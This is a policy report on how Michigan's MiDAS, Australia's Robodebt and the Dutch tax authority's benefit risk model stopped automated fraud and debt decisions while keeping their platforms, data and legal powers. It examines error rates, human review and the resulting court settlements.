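# Ending Automated Decisions While Keeping the Platform and Data: MiDAS, Robodebt and the Dutch Tax Authority

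## What stops and what stays when automated decisions are ended

Government agencies use large computer systems to take benefit applications, calculate amounts, send payments and search for overpayments. Some agencies also let the computer decide cases, so that a fraud finding or a debt took effect before any staff member had looked at it. Michigan's MiDAS system and the Australian scheme known as Robodebt worked this way. The Dutch tax authority used a computer model to choose which benefit applications staff should check. Between 2015 and 2020, the three governments stopped these practices but kept much of the surrounding computer systems.

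A government can stop an automated system from making decisions without taking the system apart. *Decision authority* is the power to produce a result that binds a person, such as a fraud finding, a debt or a cancelled payment. A *partial reversal* takes decision authority away from an automated system but keeps some or all of its software, data, contracts or legal basis. *Dismantling* removes those parts by deleting code and records, closing data feeds, ending contracts or repealing powers. A government that says it has "stopped the system" could honestly mean either.

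### One benefit case in seven parts

Maria, an invented claimant, loses a warehouse job at the end of January and draws unemployment benefit through February and March. She truthfully reports no earnings for those two months. In July the benefit agency sends her a letter accusing her of hiding wages and demanding that she repay the benefit plus a penalty, though nobody there has read her file.

This sequence is close to that of MiDAS, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described as a chain in which an automated flag led to an automated questionnaire, then to a determination, a notice of fraud and collection. Maria's letter depends on seven parts: a data feed, matching, a rule or score, a decision, notice and collection, a supplier contract, and a legal power. A government can stop any one of them without stopping the others.

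The data feed is a file of wages that employers send to the state every quarter. It gives Maria's pay from January to March as a single sum. The file keeps arriving after automated decisions end unless the government also closes the feed, which would leave the agency with no outside information about her wages. The government could instead keep the feed and ask for better data. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency took this milder course after MiDAS, committing in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) to obtain wage records that let staff attribute pay to a particular week.

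Data matching compares records that different bodies hold on the same person and flags discrepancies. Here the computer compares Maria's claim, which shows zero earnings, with her employer's quarterly sum. The result is only a question about Maria, which a member of staff might settle with a phone call. Matching predates automated decisions and can continue after they end. Manthorpe (2021), then Australia's federal ombudsman, wrote in *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* that the country's matching programme dated to the 1990s and that staff investigated discrepancies by hand before Robodebt. A stop could also end the matching or limit it to certain years or kinds of income. Otherwise discrepancies keep accumulating, and someone has to decide what to do with them.

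A rule or a score flags the discrepancy as suspicious. The rule in Maria's case spreads the quarterly sum evenly over the weeks, so part of her January pay appears to fall in February and March. Another agency might use a numerical score that estimates how likely a claim is to contain an error. Removing a faulty rule can be a small change. The U.S. Department of Labor disallowed this kind of wage averaging in Michigan, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), but the rest of MiDAS stayed in service. Withdrawing a score can leave more behind, because developers may have fitted it to thousands of old cases that are still on file.

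Suspicion becomes binding at the decision step. The computer records fraud against Maria because she did not return a questionnaire in time. The obvious way to stop this is human review, a rule that a staff member must examine a case before a decision takes effect. Human review takes decision authority from the computer but leaves the other six parts running. Maria's file still reaches the reviewer because the computer flagged it, and it still contains the computer's version of her wages. How far the review protects her depends on the reviewer's time and evidence, and on whether the reviewer has discretion (a legal power to choose whether to act) and actually considers using it.

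Some staff involvement does not guarantee a correct decision. In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency went back over cases that MiDAS had identified and staff had then handled to some degree. By May, the agency reported, it had overturned nearly half of those rechecked so far. Most of the overturned cases rested on averaged wages, a fault introduced before staff became involved.

The next steps are notice and collection. The computer issues Maria's letter and, when she does not pay, takes the money from her tax refund or wages. A government could pause all collection until staff have rechecked the debts, but Manthorpe found that Services Australia, the agency behind Robodebt, kept recovering debts until staff had sorted them one by one and identified those based on averaged income. The agency had also sent letters warning Australians with unfinished reviews that it could average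 their income, and Manthorpe was concerned that these warnings might still influence them after it had stopped raising debts on that basis alone.

When a company builds or maintains the software under contract, the agency could end the contract or pay the company to remove a single function. If the contract covers everything from Maria's application form to her weekly payment, ending it is a far bigger step than ending automated fraud findings. Dependence on a supplier can also make a function hard to remove, and perhaps just as hard to restore. In a response to auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said its aging system and its dependence on its vendor affected its ability to make necessary system changes.

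All the other parts depend on legal power. Statutes let the agency obtain Maria's wage records, demand repayment and impose penalties, and a statute may also allow a computer to make the decision. A legislature can repeal these powers, and a court can find that the agency never had one of them. When managers stop a system on their own authority, the statutes do not change, and later managers can restart it. An agency can also keep its powers after correcting individual cases. Services Australia cancelled debts based on averaging, but, as Manthorpe pointed out, it could still raise a new debt for the same period from payslips or bank statements.

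### The three main cases

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began working with private contractors in 2011 on software to automate as much of the claims process as possible, according to Justia's case summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc., No. 21-1407 (6th Cir. 2023)* (2023). The state was short of money after the 2008 economic crisis and hoped for efficiency, less fraud and more revenue, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went into service in 2013. It issued fraud findings and penalties, many without staff review, a practice the agency called auto-adjudication. In August 2015 the agency ended auto-adjudication and assigned fraud findings to trained staff. MiDAS was still in use in 2023, when the agency signed a contract to replace it,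 according to the agency's announcement, *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023).

Robodebt is the popular name for the Income Compliance Program, which Australia's Department of Human Services, later Services Australia, started in 2015. The agency compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their tax records and asked them to explain any discrepancy. If they did not fully explain it, the agency spread their yearly or part-yearly income evenly over fortnights, a method called income averaging, and raised a debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based only on averaged tax data. The programme's latest online system was still operating when Manthorpe reported in April 2021.

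In the Netherlands a branch of the tax authority, Toeslagen ("allowances"), helps households with costs such as rent and childcare. State secretary A.C. van Huffelen explained its risk model to parliament in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Between April 2013 and November 2019 Toeslagen ran the model every month over its draft decisions on rent and childcare allowances, and staff checked the applications with the highest risk scores. Managers shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law. In November 2021 the payment system that supplied the draft decisions, TVS, was still in use, and Toeslagen was evaluating a small trial of a new selection model.

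The Dutch model mainly selected people for a check, after which an official decided, whereas MiDAS and Robodebt produced findings and debts that bound people. This difference affects every comparison of the Dutch model with the other two. In Maria's case, the Dutch model would correspond to the score, and her file would go to someone who saw neither the score nor why it had been selected.

Selection still harmed applicants. Toeslagen withheld payment on new applications while staff checked them, sometimes for months, and van Huffelen acknowledged in the letter from the Ministerie van Financiën that Toeslagen had wrongly corrected allowances when documents were missing or badly filed. But staff already decided the applications that the model selected, so switching it off did not take decision authority away from a computer. Building another selection model does not by itself give a computer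 that authority. The Dutch case is therefore a partial reversal only in a loose sense.

### Why agencies keep the platform

Keeping a platform can be reasonable, because the same software often pays the benefits. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on MiDAS to process workers' claims and employers' payments, according to its *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022). If the agency had shut MiDAS down in August 2015 without a replacement, people with valid claims could have gone unpaid. The Dutch TVS likewise calculates allowances from a household's income, composition and costs, and that calculation is needed whether or not the results are used in a risk model.

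Old records can also be needed for refunds. Services Australia had no marker in its system for debts based on averaging, so staff had to check the records debt by debt to find out who should get a refund. If the agency had dismantled the system so thoroughly that it deleted those records, many of the people it had wronged would have found it harder to get their money back.

An agency can replace a platform and still keep its data. Michigan's agency fully launched a new platform, MiUI, on 9 November 2026 and permanently shut down MiWAM, the web portal through which workers used MiDAS. It moved current and historical account information to MiUI, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026), so people with existing claims don't have to file again, which most would probably welcome.

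### Handing decisions back to a computer

*Renewed delegation* means giving decision authority back to an automated system, whether the old one or a successor. Australia may be doing this with the Targeted Compliance Framework, a scheme separate from Robodebt that imposes demerits, suspensions and cancellations on job seekers who miss required activities. The government suspended parts of it after investigators found some automated payment cancellations legally invalid, and the employment department has since announced a return in stages through late 2026 and early 2027 (People Matters, 2026). How far this amounts to renewed delegation depends on which decisions the computer makes once the penalties return.

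*Latent capacity* is the retained ability to resume automated decisions faster or more cheaply than by building a new system. Suppose Maria's agency has kept its wage feed, matching software and letter templates, and has only barred the computer from issuing findings. Resuming might then take little more than changing a setting and giving staff a new instruction. An agency that had closed the feed and deleted the rules would need new data agreements, new code and a round of testing. What an agency keeps must also be usable. When Toeslagen started work on its new selection model in 2020, it considered it undesirable to reuse the old model's examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it started over.

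*Hysteresis* is dependence on history, which means that conditions too weak to cause a change may still be enough to keep or restore it. In an invented example, an agency expects automated decisions to save it $10 million. Building a system would cost $15 million, and restarting a retained one would cost $2 million. An agency that had never had a system would not build one, but an agency that still had the parts would restart it. If B is the expected saving, C the cost of building and R the cost of restarting, an agency's history determines whether it automates when R < B < C. When B is greater than C, both agencies would automate, so a return to automation is no evidence that the leftover parts mattered.

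R, the cost of restarting, includes more than engineering. After a scandal, an agency may face court orders, extra legal checks and public distrust, which together could raise R above what an agency with no earlier system would pay to build one. Having automated before would then make the agency less likely to automate again.

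## Michigan: human sign-off on the same fraud-detection platform

In August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency made trained staff responsible for fraud findings, but it kept MiDAS, which continued to flag claims and calculate penalties for years.

### How MiDAS turned a discrepancy into a fraud finding

MiDAS opened to claimants in October 2013. It followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, and could not determine whether a claimant had meant to deceive anyone. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in December 2020, describes each step.

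The process started when a worker's claim did not match an employer's report. The employer might report wages for weeks when the worker drew benefits, or say that the worker had quit. Steve Gray, a University of Michigan law professor who ran a nonprofit for unemployed workers, said in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* that the software treated any such mismatch as possible fraud by the worker alone. The agency also used MiDAS to check old claims, some from 2007.

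The agency's own arithmetic caused some of the mismatches. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 before his layoff in February 2014 and nothing in the rest of that 13-week quarter. According to a federal lawsuit that Bridge Magazine described in 2017, MiDAS spread the money over the whole quarter. That comes to about $724 a week, including the weeks after the layoff. The agency told Grifka he owed nearly $13,000 and took a federal tax refund of about $8,500, which it later returned.

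After flagging a mismatch, MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire. Workers had 10 days to answer if they had chosen online correspondence and 14 if they used paper. Unlike the agency's earlier questionnaires, the new form did not give facts about the allegation or warn that failing to answer would lead to a fraud finding. MiDAS often posted it to an online account that the worker had stopped checking when the benefits ended.

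If a worker did not answer in time, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers, such as having applied because they needed the money, also produced a finding of intentional fraud, even when the worker wrote that any mistake was unintentional. The state's auditor general criticised this in April 2016, along with vague allegations and notices sent repeatedly to addresses from which earlier letters had been returned. The agency agreed with the findings, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*.

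MiDAS usually made its findings at night. It then sent two notices with the same title and form number, one about the overpayment and one about the fraud, and neither explained why the agency thought the worker had acted on purpose. In a third document, the agency demanded the overpaid benefit plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500. For Patti Jo Cahoo, after whom the federal case is named, the overpayment was $7,095 and the penalty was $28,380.

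The worker had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and, if the worker did not pay, instructed the state and federal tax authorities to divert the worker's refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the worker's wages. The agency collected $5,983.71 this way from another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, between May 2014 and July 2016. Mendyk's file showed that MiDAS had moved her cases from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, late in the evening. She accepted that she had reported her wages wrongly but said it was a mistake, and MiDAS could not distinguish mistakes from intentional misreporting.

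Michigan had 7,164 unemployment fraud cases in 2013, 23,385 in 2014 and 25,472 in 2015, according to figures in Bridge Magazine. State auditors reviewing MiDAS found that more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge by April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016).

In June 2023 a federal appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from a suit by Cahoo, Mendyk and two others (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*). The court found that these four had received some notice and a chance to appeal before the agency took any money, and that no clearly established law forbade such procedures. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

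### What changed in August 2015

Sharon Moffet-Massey, then the agency's director, ordered the automatic fraud findings switched off after staff warned her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. The U.S. Department of Labor was reviewing the agency at the time, and in September one of its administrators wrote that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". Moffet-Massey replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The department formally found a violation in November. The agency thus gave up the practice while still defending its legality. The Michigan Legislature did not pass *House Bill No. 4982* (2016), which requires additional notice and examination before a fraud finding, until December 2016.

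An agency spokesman said in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) that under the new procedure, trained staff investigated each case and decided themselves whether it was fraud, contacting the worker or employer if they needed more information. The agency also withdrew 8,500 flagged cases that were waiting for a judge and gave them to staff. By late September, staff had reviewed 7,328 of these and confirmed fraud in 8%, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015).

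Switching off the decision step protected people not yet accused of fraud, but for another 17 months the state kept collecting from those already accused. Jason Doss, a Ford worker, had lost a quarter of each paycheck since March 2015 over a fraud debt he disputed. On 11 January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting on findings from the MiDAS period unless staff had individually reviewed and confirmed them, as Associated Press (2017) reported. The order gave the agency 45 days to comply, and the agency took $212.57 from Doss the following week.

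The February 2017 settlement of the same lawsuit made the agency's new practices binding. The agency had to review every fraud case from the period, stop collecting on those findings, and give people notice and a chance to respond before any future collection. It had to end income spreading, and it agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email and to hold off collection during an appeal. The workers' lawyers won two years of reports on new fraud findings, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (2017). None of these terms required the agency to give up MiDAS.

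### Checking the error rates

The best-known number about MiDAS is an error rate of 93%. It comes from a first batch of 22,427 cases, out of about 53,600, that staff had rechecked by December 2016. MiDAS had decided all of the cases in this batch alone. Staff overturned 20,965 of them (93.5%) and upheld 1,462, according to Associated Press (2017). The rate is right for that batch, but there is no sign that the agency chose the cases at random.

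The full review found a lower reversal rate. In August 2017 the agency's parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, reported on 62,784 cases in which the accused person had not appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). MiDAS had resolved 40,195 of these without an investigator, and staff reversed 85% of them. An investigator had taken part in the other 22,589, and staff reversed 44% of those. If the whole first batch was among the 40,195, the reversal rate for the remaining computer-only cases was about 74%. 85% is therefore the better estimate for fully automated findings as a whole.

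A worker whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. In most reversals, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Staff also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often would not do, so some reversals reflect missing evidence more than proof of innocence. The original fraud findings were still wrong, because the agency had imposed a penalty for intent it could not show.

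The gap between 85% and 44% is an unreliable measure of the benefit of having a person involved, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. Those it referred may have involved stronger evidence of fraud, in which case fewer would have been reversed whoever decided them. "Involvement" was also a loose category. In several of the files before the federal court, an employee had opened the case and MiDAS had then issued the finding within hours or seconds.

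Where staff did make the decision, they used the same logic trees. Michelle Davison's file had employees' names beside all but one of the relevant entries. The agency had posted her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived. Davison gave the agency a new address, but it did not resend the questionnaire, and two weeks later it issued another fraud finding. She won on appeal in 2017.

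According to interim figures, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 staff-involved cases by May 2017. In 72% of those reversals, the reason was that the finding rested on averaged wages. Excluding them leaves about 1,900 reversals, or 13% of the cases reviewed. The agency published no such breakdown for the computer-only cases, so there is no way to tell whether the gap between the two groups would remain after the same adjustment. Still, the investigators had evidently let through thousands of findings based on a bad wage rule. Requiring their sign-off would not have caught those errors if they had to keep applying the rule.

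None of these rates measures how accurate staff were after August 2015. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of appealed cases. That figure covers benefit disputes of every kind, and people often bring new facts to a hearing, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the fraud findings were.

### Were 20,000 or 40,000 people wrongly accused?

News reports and later histories give different totals because they count different things, and they often turn cases into people.

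| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20,965 | Fraud findings overturned in the first batch | Associated Press |
| About 40,000 | People whose cases were under review in early 2017 | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
| 49,910 | People covered by the final review | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |

The final number of overturned findings was 43,928, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). WCMU's *State unemployment fraud review vindicates over 44-thousand* (2017) reported this as a number of people, though one person could have several findings. Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, which matches the number under review before the agency knew how many it would clear.

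The published totals imply that at least 31,000 people, and at most about 44,000, had a false fraud finding. Staff upheld 18,856 of the 62,784 findings, so at most 18,856 of the 49,910 people had every finding against them upheld. "About 20,000" is therefore too low as a count of people. The figure of 40,000 is possible, but it was never a count of those cleared.

### Why reviewers defer to the computer

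Michigan's remedy, human sign-off, is common, but the policy researcher Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such oversight often fails. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. People tend to accept a computer's output and stop looking for evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. When they override the computer, they often do so in the wrong cases. Green also warned that an oversight rule can make a flawed system look safe enough to keep, while shifting the blame for its mistakes to front-line staff. He proposed requiring agencies first to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it as intended.

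Later experimental work partly supports Green's doubts. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. Judging fraud is different from choosing job applicants or borrowers, but an employee who signs off on flagged claims also has to notice from a single file that the advice is bad.

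In Michigan, deference to the computer had causes besides psychology. CSG Government Solutions, a consultant on the project, had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too harsh. Instead of full automation, CSG suggested that MiDAS propose a decision and an examiner review it, with any examiner who disagreed sending the case to a manager for approval. Disagreeing with the computer would then have taken two people instead of one, so a reviewer with a long queue would have had a reason to agree even without much automation bias.

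Missing records were another obstacle. MiDAS could not read some documents workers had faxed to the agency, and other records were lost in the move from the old mainframe, according to judges' decisions and internal reports described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. In April 2014 a judge threw out a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaper who had correctly reported that he had quit his job. A reviewer who looked only at the MiDAS file could also have missed such a report.

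There is still a good case for human review. The strongest evidence is the agency's own recheck, in which staff overturned almost 44,000 findings in cases that MiDAS had flagged. They could ask for new information and no longer had to accept averaged wages. In the interim figures, 15% of reversals in staff-involved cases came after someone contacted the worker and learned something new, and another 7.5% rested on information that had arrived after the original decision. A computer applying the old rules to the old file would have missed this information. But these reviewers knew the findings were under suspicion, and staff handling routine new cases might be less sceptical.

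Human review seems to help when staff can both get evidence from outside the system and reject its rules. The August 2015 procedure at least partly gave them access to outside evidence, because it provided for contacting the worker or employer. Whether they could reject the rules depended on what the agency told them to do with the wage data, so the settlement's ban on income spreading may have mattered as much as the sign-off.

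### Automatic holds during the pandemic

The sign-off rule applied to fraud findings, but MiDAS could still affect a worker before anyone made a finding. As late as March 2020, a worker who made a mistake in a claim could face a fraud accusation for choosing "I needed the money" from a menu, according to court records and testimony cited by Bridge Michigan. Steve Gray, the former critic of the system, was the agency's director by then.

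When the pandemic closed businesses that spring, MiDAS flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud, and payments stopped for weeks or months. Tonya Bosman, a restaurant server in Detroit, tried more than 30 times to upload proof of her identity. By 6 July the agency had resolved 445,000 of the flagged claims, but it did not disclose how many were fraudulent. About 95,000 accounts and new claims were still frozen.

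Gray defended the holds by saying that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was acting on police information about impostors and had not concluded that the people affected had committed fraud. A hold is indeed not a finding of fraud, but this also meant that the agency could hold payments without the review that the 2015 reform required. The agency later told auditors that MiDAS was programmed to allow a stop payment when the agency received conflicting information about a claim outside the federal pandemic programmes. A two-month hold could do much the same damage as a wrong decision to someone with rent due.

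More human review could not clear the holds quickly either. Gray told lawmakers that MiDAS flagged more eligibility questions than staff could investigate. Of 37,000 cases with such a question in April 2020, the agency resolved 20% within three weeks, compared with 74% over the previous five years. Workers without a disputed claim fared much better, and 90% of first payments that month went out within three weeks of the person being found eligible.

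That same spring the agency also screened some claims too little. It used its Fraud Manager tool to check claims automatically before payment, but from 5 April to 19 May 2020 an error in the order of processing let people file a claim, certify it and receive a first payment on the same day, before the check. The consultancy Deloitte identified the error in a review summarised in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA releases report on potential fraud exposure* (2020).

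The agency's own deliberate decisions increased its exposure to fraud. In April it switched off many of Fraud Manager's filters because it feared they were catching too many legitimate claims, and it moved key investigators to help process payments. It also suspended a 10-day wait that gave employers time to dispute a claim. These choices were understandable when weekly claims had risen from about 5,000 to a peak of more than 388,000, but criminal groups were filing false claims across the country at the time. The agency turned the filters back on and re-established its investigations unit on 22 May. Its announcement gave no figure for the money lost through the sequencing error.

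These events complicate any argument for simply removing automated checks. Staff could not have examined hundreds of thousands of claims a week by hand, and paying them all unchecked would have invited theft. An automatic flag could have sent suspicious claims to staff while payments continued, but some of the money would have gone to impostors and been hard to recover. The agency had to risk either paying impostors or withholding payments from genuine claimants, and within a few months it had done both.

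MiDAS was also still calculating penalties long after staff had taken over the fraud findings. In December 2023 state auditors reported that the agency had set penalties too low at least 49% of the time over a 20-month period and might have missed $840 million. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, they blamed incorrect programming in the fraud software, on which the agency relied extensively. This time the errors favoured people found to have committed fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) that it was dealing with the problems and would replace the system.

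### The Bauserman settlement

The 2017 federal settlement changed the agency's practices but included no damages. Separately, the agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million to people after reversing the findings against them. The refunds did not cover a home or car that someone might have lost in the meantime. A second lawsuit, in state court, sought compensation for such harm.

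Its lead plaintiff, Grant Bauserman, had drawn benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it declared its own findings "null and void," and by the time it returned the money, Bauserman had sued.

The state argued that the law did not allow people to claim damages from it for violating Michigan's constitution. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could, unless the constitution left enforcement to another branch of government or that branch had provided an adequate remedy. Bauserman and the other plaintiffs could therefore seek money for the loss of property without due process. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create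 this right to damages. The third would have kept the courts' existing test, which weighed several factors, and held that it did not allow damages in this case.

Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. A court gave final approval in January 2024, and about 3,000 people shared the money, according to Carr, a small part of the tens of thousands whom MiDAS had wrongly accused. The settlement covered only people whose fraud findings MiDAS had first issued through auto-adjudication and from whom the agency began collecting on or after 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023). That date is exactly six months before Bauserman filed suit, which matches the time limit the courts had applied to his claim. MiDAS had been issuing findings for more than a year by then, and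 people from whom the agency had first taken money before that date got no share of the settlement.

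## Robodebt: ending income averaging while data matching continued

Before Robodebt, data matching found far more discrepancies between benefit and tax records than staff could investigate. Robodebt was a way to turn the rest into debts. The government ended income averaging in 2019, but the matching continued, and from 2020 it used much more detailed data.

### Manual reviews and the backlog

From 2004 the benefits agency compared the income recipients reported with the pay their employers reported to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). Officers then investigated the files with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment, about 20,000 a year according to the Royal Commission into the scheme, whose overview is reproduced at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An officer read the file, asked the recipient about the difference and, if that did not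 settle it, required the employer to supply more specific pay records. The agency might raise a debt only after these checks.

Officers already averaged income before Robodebt, as a last resort when neither the recipient nor the employer supplied figures. They may have done so more often than "last resort" suggests. Services Australia told Manthorpe that in small samples of its earlier compliance work, 17% of the activity in 2009 and 24% in 2011 led to debts based at least partly on averaged tax data, though it did not explain how it chose the samples. Going back to manual reviews alone would therefore not have ended averaging.

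In November 2014 an official at the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, described a large backlog of data matches in an email that appears in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Tax data for 2013–14 had flagged 260,000 people, but the department could review only about 30,000 of the highest-risk cases that year. Colleagues had counted another 866,857 unexamined matches from the three previous years. The official proposed calculating debts automatically, without requiring employers to confirm anything, and presented this as a way to clear the old discrepancies before electronic payroll reporting brought better data, which the department then expected in 2016.

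The plan had a legal problem from the start because Australian law assesses employment income fortnight by fortnight, and a yearly average cannot show what someone was entitled to in a given fortnight. An official at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, pointed this out in November 2014, and one of the department's lawyers gave similar advice in December. Cabinet ministers approved the scheme in March 2015 based on a proposal that left out averaging and listed no need for new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a Human Services manager had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the proposal was being prepared.

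### How averaging created a debt

The employer's yearly figure had previously been a reason to open a file, but under Robodebt it was enough to raise a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The department also went back about five years and added a 10% penalty.

Daniel, an invented cook, earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, a total of $26,000, and claims no benefit. He then loses his job and, from January to June, draws a benefit of $500 a fortnight and truthfully reports no earnings. Australia's financial year runs from July to June and has 26 fortnights, so his earnings average $1,000 a fortnight over the year. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit and loses 50 cents for every dollar above that.

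| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit he received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | $50 |

On the averaged figures, Daniel should have received only $50 a fortnight from January, because half of the $900 above the allowance comes off his $500. He appears to have been overpaid by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850 that the penalty raises to $6,435, when he actually owes nothing. Averaging also implies that he could have claimed $50 a fortnight while he was working, but he had not applied, so nothing offsets the debt.

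If Daniel's employer had told the ATO that he worked only from July to December, the computer would have spread the $26,000 over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

Averaging can produce the right total. Under the same simple rules, someone who draws benefit all year and earns between $100 and $1,100 every fortnight loses 50 cents of benefit for each extra dollar, whenever it arrives, so averaging does not change the year's total. The total can be wrong when earnings move outside that range, sometimes in the recipient's favour. A person who earns nothing one fortnight and $200 the next should lose $50 of benefit, but an average of $100 produces no reduction. Social Services had warned in its 2014 policy advice that averaged debts could be too low as well as too high. Overall, though, averaging favoured the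 government, as Human Services found in December 2014 when its own analysis of the three-year backlog put the increase in debts at 13.06%.

Daniel would first have received a letter telling him to check his income online. If he correctly confirmed that he had earned $26,000 that year, the computer could average the figure and raise the debt, with no warning of this on the website. The result was the same if he ignored the letter or never received it. Many former recipients had moved or no longer looked at their online accounts, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The department had left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. It had also advised recipients on its website that they needed to keep payslips for only six months.

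From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, according to the department's figures in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. It recovered the money from current benefits and tax refunds and used debt collectors to pursue people who did not respond.

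The department first responded to the public outcry by improving the website. It paused the online system in January 2017, began releasing an easier version in February and introduced a third, called Check and Update Past Income, in October 2018. Both new versions still used income averaging. In April 2017 the ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled that investigation. The government gave up averaging in 2019 but kept the software.

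### What each step of the stop removed

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. The announcement of 19 November then removed the averaging rule for new debts but left existing debts in place.

Ending income averaging also left about 240,000 reviews open. Manthorpe found that staff kept contacting people for information and, when they could not reach someone, finished the review with whatever that person had already provided. By 10 September 2020, 199,065 reviews were still open. A national pause on debts during the pandemic, from April to November, partly explains the slow progress, but Services Australia could also no longer use averaging to close a case without hearing from anyone.

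On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made orders, with both sides' consent, in *Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia*, a case brought by a woman with a Robodebt debt. The court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that Amato owed the money. The orders formally settled only her case, but hundreds of thousands of other debts rested on the same kind of evidence and would have been hard to defend after that.

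The case did not remove the agency's powers to add penalties or seize tax refunds. Browne and Brumby-Rendell explain in *Rewinding Robodebt* that the Commonwealth conceded it had lacked the evidence to justify Amato's 10% penalty. Taking her tax refund was unlawful because she owed no debt. The court did not separately consider whether the agency had met the other legal conditions for seizing a refund, so it was unclear whether that practice would change.

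On 29 May 2020, the government announced that it would refund repayments on existing debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The refunds came to $721 million for 373,000 people, an average of about $1,900. Services Australia also set aside almost 50,000 other debts on which nobody had yet paid anything. As staff went through the files, the number of debts they identified as averaged rose from about 470,000 at the announcement to 525,648 in August, roughly 70% of all the debts the programme had raised.

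The refund decision did not cover debts officers had raised by averaging before July 2015. At first it also excluded people who had appealed to a tribunal and lost, about 1,400 of whom had averaged debts. They had done more than most to challenge the agency and risked being worse off for it. Manthorpe urged Services Australia to find a way to refund them, and the agency was discussing the problem with Social Services. People still had to repay debts based on payslips or other evidence.

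Accounts reasonably differ on when Robodebt ended, because income averaging stopped while data matching and income reviews continued. King (2023), in *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*, dates the end to June 2020. However, Services Australia gradually resumed raising debts from its income reviews after 2 November 2020 and resumed collecting them in February 2021.

### The tax and payroll feeds

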